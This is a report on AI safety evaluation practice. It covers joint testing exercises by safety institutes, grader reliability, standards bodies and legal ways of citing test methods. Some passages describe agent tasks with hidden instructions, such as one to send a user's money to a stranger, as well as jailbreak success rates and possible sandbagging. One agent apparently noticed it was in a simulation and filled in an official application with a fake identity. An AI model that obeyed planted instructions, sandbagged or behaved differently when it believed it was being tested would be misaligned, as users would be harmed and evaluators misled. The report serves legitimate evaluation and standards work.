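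The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated all or part of it into nine other languages, and Singapore ran both models on the translations. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Annotators at the institutes, mostly native speakers, made the same two judgements, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the model.

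On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japan's own tests, jailbreak prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Privacy was an exception, since both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

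Some answers were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request. A French prompt told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and so passed. Some Telugu answers were so garbled that the annotator could mark them as harmless. When a model handles a language poorly, its safety score therefore partly reflects that lack of ability, and could get worse as the model improves.

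### Agents with tools

Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In Singapore's strand, two agents each attempted 156 tasks per language with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious requests that the agent had to refuse. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one contained a password.

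Model A, the larger one, passed 46% of tasks on average across languages, and Model B passed 23%. These rates are far below those in the second exercise, which could mean that models are less safe as agents than in conversation. But the two exercises used different models and tasks, and an agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools.

An agent could also score higher because it was less capable. Model B scored about 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and predicted that both agents would become less safe as their Farsi improved.

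In the UK's strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They ran ten attempts at each puzzle, then changed one setting at a time. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, the choice of benchmark affected the results more than any other factor. In one comparison, Model E, the stronger of the two, scored 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench.

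### Why two institutes get different scores

Two institutes that agree on the model and the benchmark can still diverge at every later step, starting with the prompt. The prompt had a large effect in the pilot, but its effect was less clear for agents. On Intercode, two alternative prompts each lowered Model E's success rate by about 5 points, while one of them lowered Model F's by less than a point. The analysis of all the runs together found no significant effect from the prompt.

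Translation can change what a test measures, and so can differences in copyright law. An English prompt asked a model to forge someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. A prompt about copying *The Waste Land* tested for a copyright violation in some countries, but not in Canada, where the poem is out of copyright. In tests of agents, the translations of the task and the tools must also match. Some agents turned Telugu names back into English letters, then couldn't find them in records that used Telugu script.

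Temperature affected the two models in the hacking strand differently. When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct actions and its average score fell by 39%. Model F changed little, possibly because its other settings limited it to the 64 most likely tokens at each step, while Model E had no such limit. Two institutes that agreed only on a temperature might therefore still run different tests.

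The published account of this result contains a mistake. The results show that Model E declined, but Seah and colleagues name Model F in their key findings, as does UK AISI in its summary of the work, *International joint testing exercise*. A code that cited the summary would repeat the error.

Less is known about the effect of the company or computer system that hosts the model. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated tests on slightly different systems to look for an effect, but the main findings do not quantify it.

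An agent's tools and token budget also affect its results. When the testers removed the tool for running Python code, the agents usually found another way to run it, and success fell only slightly. But token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so removing the tool could have reduced success much more under a tight budget. The actual budget was generous. Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes.

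The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were more than necessary to estimate it. However, Model E both solved and failed 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks across repeated attempts, and Model F did so on 45, so a pass@k score would still depend heavily on k.

Faults in the test environment can look like failures of the model. Agents in one Intercode task were told to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Stronger models could probably have worked around many of these faults, but an institute that repaired the environment first might still report a higher score for the same model.

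### When graders disagree

Even with identical answers, two institutes can report different scores if they grade them differently. In the second exercise, the AI grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese, the highest rate. Japan's institute published a detailed comparison for 400 prompts:

| Answers in the Japanese test | Model 1 | Model 2 |
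|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the AI grader | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable answers the AI grader missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers the AI grader rejected | 0 | 0 |

If a code allowed no more than 5% unacceptable answers, Model 2 would meet the limit when graded by the AI but exceed it when graded by people. The AI grader's marks also needed a correction of 10 points for Model 1 but about 5 for Model 2, even though the language, prompts and grader were the same. Checking an AI grader on one model therefore doesn't show how much to correct its marks for another.

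The AI grader most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned possible legal issues but also explained what condition the hair should be in. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it.

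Grading agents was harder, because the grader had to judge a whole series of actions. UK AISI put the average disagreement with people at about 23% for one AI grader and 28% for the other. Both tended to be too lenient, and they generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Overall pass rates can hide this disagreement. Japan's institute compared one AI grader with people on one agent's English tasks, and its percentages convert to these counts:

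| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Innocent request with hidden instructions | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Innocent request that is easy to mishandle | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The AI grader and the people both arrived at a total of 56%, but they must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks. The grader was too lenient on malicious requests and too strict on hidden instructions, and the two errors cancelled out. A company that checked its AI grader only by comparing total scores would find no errors. France's institute recommended looking at the pass rate for each type of task separately, because an overall rate is hard to interpret.

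Human reviewers are also inconsistent. The four reviewers at Korea's institute sometimes disagreed significantly, and the same reviewer could reach a different verdict on a second reading. In another case, French and English annotators saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Disagreement of this kind explains only a minority of the gaps between languages, however. Vij and colleagues found that the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases where the English verdict didn't match the verdict in another language.

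In the second exercise, the measured disagreement between people and the AI grader may also be too low. Japan's institute noted that annotators could see the grader's verdicts, which might have influenced their own. The organisers of the third exercise kept the grader's verdicts on a separate sheet.

That didn't remove the differences between human annotators. The national sections of the report on agents give Model A overall pass rates in English from 57% to 60%. For Model B on the 25 harmless English tasks without hidden instructions, Australia's section gives 12% and Japan's gives 28%, apparently for the same run, though the difference is only four tasks. Seah and colleagues note that some annotators forced a pass or fail verdict where others recorded a run as impossible to score, which may partly explain the differences.

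### What the exercises can support

The exercises show that a code of practice has to specify more than a benchmark to get comparable scores. The method it cites also has to specify the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools, how software extracts answers, and the grading rules, including what to do with runs that nobody can score. It should also specify who grades and how people check an AI grader in each language.

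The prompt is harder to standardize, because the same prompt may not suit every model. A code could instead set how much effort goes into tuning the prompt and require a record of the tuning.

The exercises are much weaker evidence about severe risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* describes the third exercise as focused mainly on improving methods, "not ranking models". The models named in the first two exercises were already public. The pilot's teams knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart. None of the three reports covers a test of models' help with biological or chemical weapons.

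Some of the practical advice may not apply to stronger models. Extra tokens barely helped models that solved about a tenth of Cybench, but UK AISI warns that a low token limit could understate the abilities of more capable ones. A model that can work through a 20-hour attack on a simulated network may well benefit from a higher limit. The institute therefore advises evaluators to try several limits on a comparable model first, then set the final limit above the point where scores stop rising.

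Test awareness could also cause a test to overstate the danger, whereas sandbagging in a test of dangerous abilities would understate it. A few agents in the fraud tasks seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and filled in an official application with it, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. It may have complied because nothing seemed real.

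The pilot's teams resolved their disagreement over GSM8K by reading each other's code and transcripts, which was easy because the questions were school maths. If two laboratories got different results on whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, the transcripts might be too dangerous to share widely, and the developer might also object to sharing them. The laboratories would then have to find the cause of the difference without the transcripts.

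## How guidance becomes a formal standard

The joint exercises showed which settings an evaluation method has to specify before two testers can expect comparable scores. An institute can publish a list of those settings as soon as its staff finish writing it, but turning the list into a formal ISO standard usually takes about three years because representatives of many countries have to agree on the wording.

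### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC jointly run the main international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution and the American National Standards Institute. An AI safety institute has no vote, but its staff can join their national body's committee, where they have to persuade the other members, many of whom work for companies that would have to follow the standard.

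Suppose UK AISI wanted to turn the ten-attempt rule from the cyber example into an international standard. The rule would go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time for comments or votes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start the project, and several must offer experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | The experts write and rewrite the text | No fixed period, often a year or more |
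| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the experts try to settle objections | 8 weeks or more |
| Draft International Standard | National bodies consult at home and vote | 12 weeks, plus time for translation |
| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no, unless the previous vote made this unnecessary | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC edit and release the standard | A few weeks |

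The comment and voting periods add up to about 40 weeks even if nobody objects. To pass the main vote, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the committee's full members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If 30 full members voted and nobody else did, eight votes against the draft would block it.

The rule would probably change before it became a standard. Some experts might say that ten attempts cost too much for small companies, and others that ten are too few for hard tasks. They could compromise by requiring "a sufficient number of attempts" and a written justification. Both sides could accept that wording, but testers would no longer know how many attempts to run.

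SC 42 can also publish technical specifications, which need less agreement and suit subjects that are still developing. ISO reviews them after three years, compared with five for a full standard.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have 34 national bodies as members, according to Euronews (2025). A draft European Standard goes to a public consultation and vote called the Enquiry, and then normally to a Formal Vote. Once it passes, every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. ISO does not require its members to do this. Companies, governments and research organisations can join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) directly. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European Standard also needs a vote by national bodies.

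Institutes' guidance takes less time to publish than a formal standard. UK AISI posted its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and the Network's best practice document drew on it 12 months later for the three-way data split. If the institute had proposed a formal standard instead, the work would have taken three years, with publication in the summer of 2028.

NIST's process falls in between. It publishes drafts and invites comments, but its own staff decide what to change, and countries don't vote. Documents such as AI 800-2 are guidance rather than formal standards, despite the word "Standards" in NIST's name.

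### Test methods and management processes

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and audits itself. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation follows it.

One of its controls requires the organisation to define and document how it will check its AI systems and by what criteria. A company that wrote "three attempts per server" in its procedures and followed it could satisfy this control. The certificate would be evidence that the company has a testing procedure and follows it, but not that the procedure could detect a dangerous model.

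SC 42 also wrote ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification that covers metrics for classifiers, which are systems that sort things into categories, such as fraudulent and honest payments. The committee could define these metrics precisely because a classifier, unlike a general-purpose model attempting to break into a network, has a fixed set of possible answers.

The 42119 series on testing AI is broader. Part 2, from 2025, explains how to apply established software-testing standards to AI systems. SC 42 has also been working on parts about red-teaming and about the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. Those two parts are the closest the committee has come to a formal evaluation method for general-purpose models, though a method for judging the quality of a chatbot's answers would be of limited use for detecting dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack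 a hospital.

ETSI's main standard on AI security, EN 304 223, requires developers to test their systems but lets them choose the procedure. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, works mainly on what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

| Text | Status | Evaluation method for general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|
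| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard | No, a management process |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Technical specification | No, metrics for classifiers |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Partly published | In part, mostly general testing methods |
| EN 18286 (JTC 21) | European Standard | No, quality management for high-risk systems |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | European Standard | No, security requirements that include testing |
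| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft guidance | Yes, for automated benchmarks |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft guidance | In part, a framework for designing assessments |
| The Network's July 2026 document | Guidance | Yes, for automated benchmarks |

The two most useful texts for testing a language model are both guidance. If a company showed the AI Office only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the office would learn almost nothing about whether the company's evaluations met Appendix 3 of the EU code.

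### Europe's harmonised standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Euronews reported that the work, due by August 2025, had slipped into 2026. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter on AI standards attributed the delay partly to the complexity of the task, limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work, so JTC 21 could not adopt an ISO text for them.

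CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations' technical boards took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the usual working groups would give final comments. A draft that then did well in the Enquiry could skip the Formal Vote. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

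Skipping the vote means that JTC 21 deals with comments from the Enquiry only in the next version of the standard, so an error that a national body points out could still appear in the published text. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. Some of JTC 21's output will never create that presumption. For example, StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned technical report that explains how the standards fit together but contains no requirements.

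EN 18286, on quality management, appears to be the first standard to complete the process. JTC 21 was about to send it to the Enquiry when the boards met in October 2025, and it came out in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, almost three and a half years after requesting it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

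The 2026 amendments to the Act gave companies more time to wait for the remaining standards. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reported that the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change. If the remaining standards arrive by the end of 2026, companies will have about a year to apply them before the December 2027 deadline.

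Providers of general-purpose models got no comparable delay, and the Commission has been able to enforce their duties since August 2026. These providers have no harmonised standard to follow, and none seems to be in preparation. Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for these providers' duties. But the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) presents JTC 21's standards as support for the high-risk requirements, and the Commission does not appear to have separately requested standards for general-purpose models.

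If the European Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, the first citation in the Official Journal would come around the middle of 2030. Until then, the EU code may have to serve in place of a standard.

### The British code that became a standard

Codes of practice usually take their technical content from standards, but for AI cyber security the British government wrote the code first, intending a standards body to adopt it.

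The work began with guidelines on secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023, with the endorsement of 19 international partners. In May 2024 the UK government opened a consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which proposed a voluntary code of practice followed by a global technical standard based on it. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, reports that 80% of respondents endorsed the plan and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

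The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from its design to the disposal of its data. The drafters used the wording of standards, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so its requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. The drafters also wrote an implementation guide, which the government planned to submit to ETSI with the code.

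ETSI published the result as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the code and 11 months after the consultation opened. The specification kept the 13 principles. National standards bodies then voted on a revised version, and ETSI released it as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, around the end of the year. The government had promised to update its own code to match ETSI's text, so any changes ETSI's members made should also appear in the British document.

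The process took much less than three years. The government brought a nearly finished text that had already been through a public consultation, and the standards body it used could approve a technical specification without a national ballot. The subject was also fairly mature. Many requirements, such as keeping an inventory of assets or publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, are ordinary security practice adapted to AI, and the drafters could cite dozens of earlier documents.

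The code is much less specific about evaluation. Developers "shall" ensure that the models and systems they release have been security tested, and "should" use independent testers with relevant skills. Companies that plan to use somebody else's model "shall" re-run evaluations on it. The code does not specify which evaluations to run, how many attempts to make or what score is good enough. The British route brought a set of duties into a European Standard within about a year and a half, but nobody has yet tried it on a test procedure whose details experts still dispute.

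EN 304 223 will also have no legal effect under the AI Act unless the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

### American drafts and a British plan

NIST is trying a similar approach with its Zero Drafts project, which it launched in March 2025. NIST collects views on a topic, writes a thorough draft, revises it after further comments, and then submits it to a standards body. The committee would start with a full text, and people who can't spend years in committee meetings would get an early say.

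NIST's first topic was testing. It published an outline in 2025 and took comments until 12 September of that year, according to Akin's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing*. BABL AI's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Outline for AI Testing and Evaluation* describes eight sections covering basic concepts, categories of testing and recommended processes. But the first full draft, published in July 2026, covered public documentation for AI systems instead. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gave a comment deadline of 16 September. The project may save time in committee, but NIST took about 16 months to produce its first full draft, and a standards body must still debate and approve it before it becomes a standard.

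A week later, on 7 August, NIST released a draft on how to build an evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method that starts from what an organisation wants to find out. The result is a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In the cyber example, the concept might be the ability to attack a business network. One block might be finding a security flaw, and one event might be a timed run on the practice servers.

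The framework covers language models and AI agents as well as older kinds of machine learning, and the draft includes a worked example. It could help with building a new test when no existing benchmark fits, a task that the Network's July document leaves out. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests", but that flexibility means two companies could both follow the four stages, build different events, and report results that can't be compared. The framework would be more useful for explaining to the AI Office why a test includes each of its parts than for settling a dispute over a score.

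Comments on AI 200-2 closed on 6 October. In its announcement, NIST asks for views on the draft's definitions, scope and usefulness but does not mention sending it to a standards body.

Six days after that deadline, UK AISI published its own plan. On 22 September, the Prime Minister had committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. UK AISI wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that some risks now emerge during a model's development. The best practice it develops with companies may later contribute to formal standards.

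The plan could affect the EU code before any standards body votes, because the code counts a method as best practice once providers accept it. A procedure that the leading developers worked out with UK AISI would probably qualify straight away, whereas one that the institute wrote alone might not. The disadvantage is that the companies would strongly influence the practices by which others judge them. The AI Office could still demand state-of-the-art evaluations.

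### When a formal standard is worth the wait

The strongest argument for formal standards is the legal protection a harmonised standard gives. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. For general-purpose models, though, this advantage is hypothetical until the Commission requests such a standard. An ISO standard on evaluation would be useful evidence of good practice but would not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

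Standards bodies also have more open formal procedures. National bodies have to consider objections, and anyone can comment on a European draft during the Enquiry. In practice, the work has been hard to follow. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub built a public tracker of the AI Act standards because understanding their progress had previously required "insider access to committee meetings" or piecing together fragments of minutes.

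The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a case about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). NIST's process may be more accessible to a small company, which can download a draft for free and email its comments without joining a committee. But NIST can reject those comments without a vote, and a foreign company has no national body to take up its objection.

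Stability lets companies and auditors build a procedure once and use it for years, but it is a drawback while the method is still improving. In 2026 UK AISI released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise. It might make three attempts at one server and thirty at another. A standard that required exactly ten attempts at each would prevent testers from using optstop, even though the tool could give a better answer for the same money.

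Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, reported that the institute's director thought the pace of development would make standards difficult to devise, because developers were already looking ahead to riskier versions of what was on the market.

Institutes also know things that a standards committee may not, because they test new models, sometimes before release, and read the transcripts when something goes wrong. Some of that knowledge is too dangerous to publish, so it could not go into a standard that anyone can buy. For example, a public standard on testing for biological weapons could describe how to recruit participants and calculate uplift, but would have to leave out the most sensitive tasks.

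Wide participation matters more for some standards than for others. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several ways for institutes to take part, and considers a globally inclusive process best for standards that benefit from as many participants as possible, such as those for interfaces and networking. A common format for evaluation logs would fit, since it becomes more useful as more organisations adopt it. A technique for getting the best performance out of current models does not need wide international agreement, and could be out of date by the time countries reached it.

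The best candidates for a formal standard are therefore the parts of an evaluation that change slowly, such as definitions, what a tester must record, how to report uncertainty, and how to check an AI grader against people. The joint exercises suggest that agreement on these would prevent many misunderstandings. The tasks, the elicitation techniques and the number of attempts are better left to guidance that an institute can revise within weeks. A standard could still require testers to state how many attempts they made and give evidence that more would not have changed the result. The company that made three attempts per server would fail that requirement, even if the committee had not agreed on ten as the number.

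## The legal ways to cite an outside method

A company has no legal duty to follow a standard or an institute's guidance until a law, a code or a contract refers to it. The wording of that reference determines who can later change the duty and how sure a company can be that it has complied.

Suppose a legislature adopts this clause: "Before releasing a model, a provider shall test how many of 100 practice servers the model can break into, and shall add safeguards if it breaks into half or more." The clause still needs a sentence on how to run the test. Suppose also that an institute has published a *Cyber Test Procedure*, whose first edition allows three attempts at each server. After new experiments, the institute publishes a second edition that requires ten. In the earlier example, the model's expected score was 39% with three attempts and 60% with ten, so the provider would have to add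 safeguards only under the second edition.

The legislature could complete the clause in six ways:

| Type of reference | Rest of the clause | Who can change the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | "The provider shall use the *Cyber Test Procedure*, first edition." | The legislature |
| Dynamic reference | "The provider shall use the current edition of the *Cyber Test Procedure*." | The institute |
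| Open clause | "The provider shall use state-of-the-art methods." | Researchers in effect, though the regulator and the courts settle disputes |
| Official endorsement | "The provider shall use a procedure that the regulator has endorsed." | The regulator |
| Safe harbour | "The provider shall use adequate methods. The regulator shall presume that a method is adequate if it follows a listed standard." | The standards body and the regulator, for providers that use the standard |
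| Duty to explain | "The provider shall publish how it incorporates standards and best practice into its tests." | Largely the provider |

### One edition, or whichever is current

Citing a fixed edition gives the provider the most certainty. The provider can read the first edition, make three attempts per server, score 39% and release the model without extra safeguards. By the time the second edition comes out, the institute, the regulator and perhaps the provider know that three attempts are too few, but the provider still complies by making three until the legislature amends the clause.

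EU tobacco law has a similar problem. Directive 2014/40 limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke and requires laboratories to measure them by named ISO methods. A machine smokes each cigarette with the ventilation holes in the filter open, but smokers cover some of the holes with their lips and fingers, so they inhale more tar than the machine records. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking argued that the authorities should use a more realistic method, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-160/20 that the directive required the ISO methods. ISO had by then published a separate standard for more intense smoking, but a reference to the older standards does not cover a new one with a different number. Leaving the holes open, like stopping at three attempts, makes the product look safer than it is.

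With a dynamic reference, the provider's model would go from below the threshold to above it on the day the institute published its second edition, without a vote in the legislature. A transition period of a few months would give the provider time to adjust, but the provider still wouldn't know today what it must do next year.

A dynamic reference also depends on the institute continuing to do good work. The American centre has had three names and, according to the ABC News report mentioned earlier, has stopped publishing its research. A clause requiring "the current guidance of the US AI Safety Institute" would now refer to a renamed body that might never issue another edition.

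American federal agencies generally cannot write dynamic references into their regulations. An agency can make an outside document binding through "incorporation by reference", which treats the document as if the agency had printed it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Under 1 CFR part 51, incorporation is "limited to the edition of the publication that is approved", which excludes later revisions. If a federal agency had incorporated the first edition of the *Cyber Test Procedure*, it would have to amend its regulation to require ten attempts, usually after public comment. Part 51 does not apply to Congress or state legislatures, which can refer to the current edition in a statute, although some state constitutions limit this.

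### EU limits on handing over decisions

The EU's main limit comes from *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 judgment. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use it can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy.

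In the example, the number of attempts in a hacking test determines whether a company must add safeguards, so a court could see the choice of number as a matter of policy rather than a technical detail that an institution could safely delegate. If the institute were British or American, EU courts would also have no power to review its decisions. In 2014 the Court accepted that the EU's financial markets agency could ban certain trades, partly because the law defined the power closely and courts could review its use. That reasoning would be hard to extend to a foreign institute.

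Lawyers disagree about how far *Meroni* applies to technical standards, which are usually voluntary. The system of harmonised standards probably stays within the *Meroni* limits because the Commission requests each standard, checks it and decides whether to cite it. The Court relied on this control in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) when it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

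A voluntary code can cite outside methods more freely. If companies promised to follow the current edition of the Network's guidance, the duty would come from their own consent, so *Meroni* would probably be less of an obstacle. The objection would return if the AI Office began to require providers that had not signed to follow the same edition.

### Open clauses, endorsements and safe harbours

An open clause such as "state of the art" needs no amendment when methods improve. The EU code mostly uses this kind of clause for evaluations. In the example, though, a provider that made three attempts per server might have complied in January and fallen short in June, after the institute's experiments. It might not learn that the duty had changed until the regulator objected.

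The clause also depends on a regulator that can win a technical argument. A provider could reply that the experiments used weaker models, or that its own servers give steadier results. If the regulator has too few experts to answer, "state of the art" may come to mean whatever the large providers already do.

Endorsement by a regulator removes much of that doubt. The regulator can examine the second edition, ask for changes, and announce the date from which providers must use it. But if the regulator endorses nothing, providers would have no lawful way to run the test under a strict reading of the invented clause, and no duty to run it under a lenient one. The EU code's one provision for endorsing the Network avoids this problem because Signatories must also consider information from other sources, but without an endorsement the Network's work would still be left out of what they must consider.

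A safe harbour combines a general duty with a more certain way to meet it. Providers can follow the listed standard without having to argue about their method, or use a better method and defend it. The EU has not yet listed a standard for general-purpose models. Listing a bad one could be worse than listing none. If the regulator had listed the first edition, a provider that scored 39% could claim to be presumed compliant, and the regulator would have to show why the listed method was inadequate.

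### Free access to binding methods

Standards bodies have traditionally sold their standards, so people may have to pay to read rules with legal effects. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in case C-588/21 P, holding that there was an overriding public interest in access because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people need to know what they contain.

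The judgment concerned requests to the Commission for harmonised standards. It did not abolish copyright in standards or make every ISO document free. NIST and the Network publish their guidance for free, so a code that cited it would avoid the problem.

Secret test questions are harder to reconcile with this principle. If a law required providers to use the institute's 100 servers and the institute published them, developers could train models to break into those servers, but if the institute kept them secret, a provider could not inspect the test that determined its duties. In the tobacco case, the Court held that ISO standards that the EU had not published could not bind the public, although they could bind companies with access to them through national standards bodies. That ruling might help a regulator that showed providers a test in confidence, but the providers could then train their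 models on it.

A legislator could instead cite a public procedure that fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring, and let an independent tester run the servers, much as Canada's institute has suggested. The provider would know how the tester reached the score without seeing the questions in advance.

### What counts as an international standard

Governments that belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) have a further reason to prefer formal standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires them to base mandatory technical rules for products on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows an international standard is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

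An institute's guidance would probably not count as an international standard. The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the organisation behind the labelling rules did not qualify, because countries could join only by invitation. The Network has had the same ten members since its launch, while the WTO has more than 160. Guidance from UK AISI or CAISI alone is even less likely to count. ISO and IEC are much more likely to qualify as international bodies.

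This puts little pressure on governments now, because no ISO standard contains a full method for testing dangerous capabilities. That could change once ISO and IEC finish their standards on testing language models. A country that required the Network's method would then have to consider whether the ISO text was relevant and, if so, be ready to explain why it was unsuitable. A weak ISO standard on hacking tests would be especially troublesome, because it would clearly be relevant.

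The agreement covers goods, and it is unclear whether a model used over the internet is a good or a service. The agreement's preference for international standards may therefore apply to a robot that contains a model but not to the same model offered through a website.

### The wording of four real texts

California, New York, South Korea and the G7 have all adopted texts on advanced AI, but none of these texts names a test for hacking or any other dangerous ability.

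| Text | Wording on outside methods | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers describe how they approach "incorporating" standards and best practices | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers describe "in detail" how they handle the same task | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | General safety duties, with technical details left to the government | In force since 22 January 2026, with a phase-in period |
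| The G7's Hiroshima code | Developers advance international technical standards and adopt them "where appropriate" | Voluntary, since October 2023 |

The three laws are much more precise about which models they cover. All define the most advanced models by the same threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Legislators can set a threshold for training compute more easily than one for a test result, because developers can estimate compute before they train a model and don't have to agree on a set of tasks.

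### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the clearest example of a duty to explain. It requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold and whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

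The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" standards. The statute is weaker, because a company could write that it had reviewed the available evaluation standards and found none suitable, and it would still have described its approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

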